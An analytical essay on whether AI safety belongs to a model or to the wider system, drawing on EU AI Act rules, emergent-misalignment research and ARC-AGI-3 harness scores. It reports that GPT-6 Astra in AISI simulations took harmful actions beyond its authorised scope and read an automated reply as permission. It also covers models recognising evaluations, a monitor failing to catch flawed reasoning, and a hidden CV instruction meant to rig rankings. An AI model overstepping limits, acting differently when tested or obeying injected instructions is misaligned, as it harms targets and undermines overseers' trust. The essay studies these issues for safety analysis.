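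The chatbot's supplier would no longer count as the provider of that specific system. It would normally have to give the employer documentation, describe the chatbot's known limitations and provide access for testing. The Omnibus spells out this help and allows fines for withholding it. But the supplier doesn't have to help if it "has clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. This is fair to a supplier that never agreed to support hiring, but it leaves the employer, who probably knows least about the chatbot, to assess it alone. A careful employer would probably not go ahead, but some employers might be careless and never learn that they had become providers.

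It is harder to tell whether the purpose has changed if the supplier advertises its chatbot for any task at work. One reading is that the supplier intended hiring along with everything else, which might make nearly every general chatbot high-risk. Another is that it intended no particular use, which would leave the duties with thousands of customers. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, acknowledges in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

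The Omnibus takes a different approach to one kind of harm: it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems that providers intend for this use, as well as systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A provider of a general image generator therefore cannot escape the ban by leaving this use out of its sales materials. Lawmakers could write this rule because they could name the forbidden output. A similar rule for hiring would be harder to write, since an unfair ranking of candidates can look exactly like a fair one.

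### What applies in December 2026

The rules for models are currently easier to enforce than the rules for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market by then comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The new bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

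The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by EU safety laws. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The developer of the model in the ranking tool already has duties under the Act, but the recruitment firm and the employer will not have the high-risk duties until December 2027. Existing data protection and discrimination laws still apply to both the firm and the employer.

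Some tools will remain exempt for longer. If the recruitment firm lawfully sells even one copy before December 2027, it can keep selling that type of tool without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. Replacing the model would presumably count as a significant change. Halving the number of people who check the rankings would greatly change the engineers' wider system, but it would not count as a significant change under the Act because the tool's design would stay the same.

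### Two levels and the joins between them

The case for two levels is strong, because the recruitment firm cannot examine how the developer trained the model, and the developer cannot know how thousands of customers will use it. Some dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, carry over from the model into many products, so it makes sense for the developer to look for them once. Others, such as unfair hiring, depend on how the model is used. Because the rules for systems are based on purpose, the supermarket also doesn't have to carry out an assessment meant for employers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) includes control, foreseeability and benefit among its principles for dividing duties between developers, companies that modify models, companies that build them into products, and deployers.

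LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* warned that responsibilities between these parties could become a "complex patchwork". Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible when a company changes a model with further training. The Commission's guidelines treat that company as a provider if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative sign of such a change is that the company used more than a third of the original training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

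If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. A recruitment firm that adapted the model with 10²¹ operations would use one ten-thousandth of that. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, for *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies making small modifications should not face undue burdens. This is reasonable for most of them, but compute is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because a short round of training can weaken a model's safeguards. The high-risk rules should eventually require the firm to test the adapted ranking tool, but there might be no such requirement on anyone for the recipe assistant.

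Shared duties can also lead each party to rely on the others. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* notes that such attacks have got past safeguards before. The developer could train the model to resist them, the recruitment firm could filter the CVs, and the employer could check surprising results. The written agreement between the developer and the firm should help if it states who does what.

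No such agreement has to cover a supplier that the employer chose independently. Suppose a job site converts CVs to a standard format before sending them to the employer, and its software drops part-time jobs. The tool then marks applicants down for employment gaps they never had, although the model and the tool have both worked as specified. The employer must ensure that the input data are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that it controls them, and it may not control the job site's software. An authority could argue that the recruitment firm should have foreseen the problem. The firm's monitoring might also reveal it, but only if somebody compared the converted CVs with the originals.

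## Whether safety can be a property of the model alone

A hiring tool can become unfair without any change to its model if a job site drops part-time work from CVs. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety generally depends on the setting in this way. They hold that, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no clear meaning until somebody specifies where a model will be used.

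### What the model cannot see

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but the text may contain only a reminder that a project deadline is close and a request to look at the attached file. The harm is in the file, which the person requesting the email doesn't have to show to the model. To guarantee that it never writes a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including honest marketing.

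Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern elsewhere. Someone planning a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary biology. A propagandist could get summaries of real news stories from a model that never states a falsehood, then add the misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones.

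A little arithmetic shows what follows. Suppose that a share *p* of the requests that look identical to the model are harmful. Answering a harmful one does damage *H*, and answering an honest one brings a benefit *B*. Since the model cannot tell them apart, refusing them all is better than answering them all only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, refusing them all is worthwhile only if the damage from answering the harmful one is more than 999 times the benefit of answering an honest one. Most phishing emails fail, so refusing to write any emails would do more harm than good. For requests that could contribute to thousands of deaths, refusal might be worthwhile even if the same share were harmful.

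The exceptions in the essay fit this inequality. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so *p* is close to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor treat memorised copyrighted text in the same way. They also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example because a model cannot detect whether the person in the image agreed. They still think developers can reasonably block all such images, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

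Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. They say that studying the model makes sense when the concern is people relying too much on flawed medical or legal advice, although the Oxford trial of medical chatbots found large problems that tests of the models alone had missed. They think safety training has some use, but that developers expect too much of it.

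They would put most defences against misuse where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about the user's purpose than a single request. They think red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour from a model, should give early warning of new abilities. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that finds a misuse it cannot prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

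Models now often have more context than they did in 2024. An agent that writes the email and also builds the linked web page has much better evidence of what the user wants. But a careful criminal can give the two jobs to different models, so the argument still holds for the people it is most important to stop. It applies much less to the incidents of 2026, in which models attacked real organisations although nobody had asked them to.

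### O'Keefe's reply

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe answered in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with several of the essay's points but rejects its general claim. He means that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, while other measures belong in the surrounding system or in the setting where people use it. He thinks that choosing where to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out the model or the system don't help.

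This is good advice about how to make people safer, but it doesn't show that anyone can judge their safety by looking only at the model. A better model may well protect the pharmacy's patients, for example, without being enough to show that they are safe. O'Keefe can therefore be right about where to intervene even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what safety depends on.

The practical disagreement is also smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept some refusals at the model level. The remaining disagreement is about how often the benefits of such measures outweigh their drawbacks. The inequality above suggests that this will vary with the kind of misuse, as O'Keefe's advice implies.

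### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two groups of specialists who work at these two levels and seldom use each other's methods. "Downstream" safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to disable it before they approach. "Upstream" safety is what developers of general-purpose models do before anyone knows how the models will be used. They test for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping human control, and then retrain the model or add safeguards.

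Upstream and downstream safety work produce evidence that is hard to combine. A downstream engineer may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours. In some upstream tests, attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that this sounds far from acceptable, but that nobody can tell whether it is without knowing the context of use.

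They propose to join the two through "deviation classes", general ways in which a model departs from what people intend, such as performing poorly on data unlike its training data. The developer would identify the classes, and the engineer would work out what each could cause in a particular application. If a self-driving car trained in France were to be used in Germany, the engineer would ask whether German road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether the car would still detect them in time.

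In the pharmacy example, the developer might report that its model rarely questions a number in its input. This behavior is harmless in itself, but knowing about it would prompt the hospital to check every place where a wrong number could enter, including the record feed. The hospital would be more likely to find the stale kidney value this way than by reading a general safety score.

McDermid and colleagues also want upstream work to borrow the idea of a common mode failure, in which two safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. If a developer trains two models on the same data and uses one to check the other, the checker may share the other model's faults. Anthropic's monitor, which accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning about where it was, failed in much this way.

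McDermid and colleagues would combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. In their sketch, evidence about a general-purpose model supports an argument about the whole system, which in turn supports an argument about whether its use is ethical. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) also calls for a whole-system argument, whether the AI is narrow or general-purpose. McDermid and colleagues call their deviation classes speculative and say that joining the two levels still needs much research. Their proposal is still more useful than a choice between the levels, because it specifies what each group should give the other.

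### Why start with the model?

An engineer who analyses the pharmacy knows who the pharmacist is, but a developer may not know who is running a model once its weights have been published or stolen. Anyone with enough hardware can run it in any harness, with no supervision and none of the original monitors, filters or trained staff. The model is the only part of the new system that the developer helped make, so any safety the developer wants to carry over has to be in the weights.

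Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an open model should be judged by how much danger it adds to what people could already do. In 2024 they and their collaborators judged the added danger low for automated discovery of software flaws. That estimate needs revisiting. OpenAI now says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two recent open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open model with Astra's cyber skills could appear in the first half of 2027.

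Further training can also remove safety that is built into the weights. In October 2026 AISI reported on a safeguard for open protein models, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. Weights can move from one system to another, which is a strong reason to work on the safety of the model itself, but it doesn't mean that safety will last.

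Another argument for starting with the model is that its dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way, can appear across unrelated settings. The clearest evidence is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) to do one bad thing, such as write insecure code, can make it behave badly on tasks unrelated to the training.

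*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that were misaligned from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity, as it ran, in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. The honesty score rose above its original level, to 74.6 or 79.4 per cent depending on the method, but between a fifth and a quarter of the answers were still misaligned. Anyone with a copy of the weights could also run the model without this correction.

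Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment from narrow training spreads broadly but unevenly. They tried several training schedules, but no strong run learned the narrow task as well while behaving better elsewhere. They could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers would be from the model's internal activity when it read the questions before the narrow training. That training also shifted the internal activity in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated ones.

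These experiments seem to be the best evidence that a safety analysis can miss dangers if it considers only the model's intended use. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its own sales advice and then analyses only financial conversations. It might approve the model without learning that the model now gives dangerous answers about medicines. Somebody has to test the model outside its intended use, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' result suggests that studying its internal activity can help show where to look. The amount of harm would still depend on who asks the bank's model about medicines and whether anything blocks the answer.

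### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of relying on the model's notes.

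| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the comparison holds within every row. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than 1 point in the other. The effect of the harness therefore depends on the effort setting, and vice versa, so the score is a property of the whole system.

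Someone who starts from the model could reasonably answer that Astra had the ability all along, and this seems right. The Provider Adapter did not contain solutions to the games. It let the model keep its own reasoning, and a person who forgot every thought between moves would also play badly. The comparison doesn't suggest that any model would do as well with the same help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two similar settings raised the score of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. That is a large gain, but Sol's score is still far below Astra's, even allowing for the different set of games.

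The two sources of improvement are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, so the change of model accounts for about 55 points of the apparent 92-point gap.

The games do not measure harmful behaviour, so we cannot tell from the scores whether Astra is more dangerous in one harness than in the other. But the scores are relevant to one kind of safety argument. McDermid and colleagues describe proposals in which a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. For harms that require great skill, such as a major cyberattack, this is the most promising way to establish safety from the model alone. However, a model's measured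 ability depends on how it is tested. A tester who had used only the Standard harness at low effort would have given Astra a score of 17.5 per cent, and AISI has found that agents show more ability when testers let them use more computing.

One harness in which a model succeeds is enough to show that the model is dangerous. An argument that a model is safe because it is weak has to cover the harnesses people will actually build, including better ones that appear after the test. Weakness also doesn't prevent harms that require little skill, since an old model that can barely play a game can still recommend a fatal drug dose.

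### Two models, one simulation

In the same month, AISI instead kept the test the same and changed the model. It put three OpenAI models through simulated security exercises and recorded harmful actions against targets outside the exercise's scope. Astra completed such an action in 29.2 per cent of its runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). All of the actions took place inside the simulation, and the testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

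Since the exercises were the same, the difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that models differ in ways that matter for safety, but it doesn't show that Astra is more willing to exceed its instructions. The percentages count completed actions, and completing one takes both willingness and skill. If both models tried in 40 per cent of their runs, and Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 16 per cent, the results would be almost exactly those that AISI reported.

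Astra is certainly more skilled. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra completed all 11 uninterrupted runs of another AISI simulation, while Sol completed none. But skill may not explain everything, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the other two models. To separate the causes, a tester would have to count attempts as well as successes.

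The set-up also differed between models. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. A person answering "no" might have reduced Astra's figure considerably, but could not have changed Sol's. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the exercise clearly to the listed local machines, Astra occasionally went outside them.

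OpenAI's own results put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test and what it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
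| AISI: completed a harmful action outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The rows measure different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, and OpenAI was testing its own product. Even so, if each model had a fixed level of safety, it would be surprising for two tests of whether models respect limits to rank them in opposite orders. A company that read only one row would choose the wrong model for at least some of its work.

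A better experiment would vary the models and the settings together. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction. It changed 12 features of the environment, six relevant to a model's strategic reasoning and six not, and estimated how much each affected unsanctioned behaviour. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges a common complaint about these tests, that researchers find bad behaviour by deliberately searching for it. Experiments that vary the environment help address this complaint, because knowing which conditions produce the behaviour makes it easier to judge whether a customer will encounter them.

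Whether the model can tell it is being tested is a particularly hard condition to vary. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of the Astra test, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may act differently than it would in real use. The problem may be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Changing the harness would not help if the model could still tell it was in a test.

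### Dispositions and losses

One philosophical reply to this evidence about settings compares a model's dispositions to the fragility of a wine glass. Fragility is a property of the glass even while the glass is safely packed, although it shows only when something hits it. In the same way, "exceeds its scope in AISI's simulation but not in OpenAI's test" might be a complicated disposition that belongs to Astra, and that somebody who understood the weights well enough could identify from them without running either test.

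This reply is right about dispositions. Emergent misalignment is a change in the model, not a fact about the people who ask it questions. But safety, in the engineers' sense, concerns losses. Whether a glass breaks on its way to a customer depends on its fragility, the packing and the driver, and knowing everything about the glass isn't enough to predict how the driver will behave. Similarly, a hospital with a complete list of a model's dispositions could predict what the model will draft from any input, but not how old the inputs will be or whether the pharmacist will read the draft.

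The exception would be a model with no disposition that leads to the loss in any setting people could put it in. This may be achievable for a narrow class of losses, such as by training a model that cannot produce sexual images of children. It is much less plausible for wrong doses or unfair rankings, because the same output can be right for one person and wrong for another.

### Objections to analysing the whole system

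A critic may object that if an analyst can draw the boundary anywhere, a system-level finding reflects the analyst's choice more than the world. The American systems theorist C. West Churchman took this problem seriously and held that whoever draws a boundary also decides which facts and whose interests will count. His student Werner Ulrich developed the idea into what is now called *boundary critique*. Ulrich's *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983) sets out twelve questions about a plan, including whom it serves, who controls it, whose expertise it relies on and who speaks for people it affects but does not consult. The planner answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be.

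A boundary can depend on judgement without being arbitrary, because people can use Ulrich's questions to state that judgement and challenge it. In the pharmacy, both the narrow and the wide boundary left the patient in the environment. This was defensible because the hospital does not direct its patients, but it also meant that nobody in the analysis had to speak for them. Asking Ulrich's questions would have revealed this.

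An analyst who studies only the model must still decide whether it includes its standing instructions, the classifiers that screen its answers, or the reasoning it keeps between requests. OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with retained reasoning, while ARC Prize's Standard harness leaves it out. Both choices are reasonable, but they produce very different scores for what people call the same model.

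Another worry is that nobody will be blamed if an analysis finds many contributors. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people keep treating safety as a model property partly because it would make accountability simple. Companies would be liable if a model broke its safety guarantees, and not otherwise. They admit that responsibility becomes "extremely messy" without this assumption. A developer could take advantage of that by blaming its customers whenever something went wrong.

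But a person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it. After the Tempe crash, both the operator and Uber's managers could be held responsible for what each had done. A system-level analysis such as STPA can also identify people whom a model-only analysis would miss, such as whoever runs the pharmacy's record feed. McDermid and colleagues likewise want developers' evidence and downstream evidence to be traceable to each other so that the right people can take responsibility.

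The worry is more justified when no one has authority over the interface between two parties' work. The EU's separate duties for models and systems address much of this problem, but they may leave nobody clearly responsible for software like the job site's CV converter. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, and they cite the principle that the party able to avoid a harm most cheaply should bear its cost. They accept that this would not be enough. Someone still has to determine which party can avoid the harm most cheaply, and the answer may differ for each kind of harm.

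The most practical objection is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to analyse. McDermid and colleagues largely concede this for present methods, since engineers do most safety analysis by hand and models change quickly. One of them advised on a simpler case in the car industry, whose safety standard allows engineers to analyse a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. The part was an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and each front wheel, or only at the rear. Covering all the arrangements was harder than analysing one real design, and a language model has vastly more possible uses than the motor had arrangements.

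But no single analyst has to cover them all. The supermarket can analyse its recipe assistant and the hospital its pharmacy, and the supermarket's analysis can be much shorter. Each would start from the developer's account of how the model tends to go wrong. McDermid and colleagues propose software that would inject simulated deviations into models to see what follows, and suggest that AI might search for new kinds of deviation. This could make the analysis much faster, though an AI searching for faults in a similar model might miss those they share.

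Dividing the work does not help someone who opens a general chatbot at home, because no hospital or supermarket stands between that person and the developer. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators concentrate on such direct uses and leave specialised uses to the authorities that already oversee fields such as shipping and medicine. The developer could also study the most common and most dangerous uses with real people, as the Oxford trial did for medical advice. Such studies would miss rare uses that nobody thought to sample, as would a test of the model alone unless the tester happened to write the right prompt.
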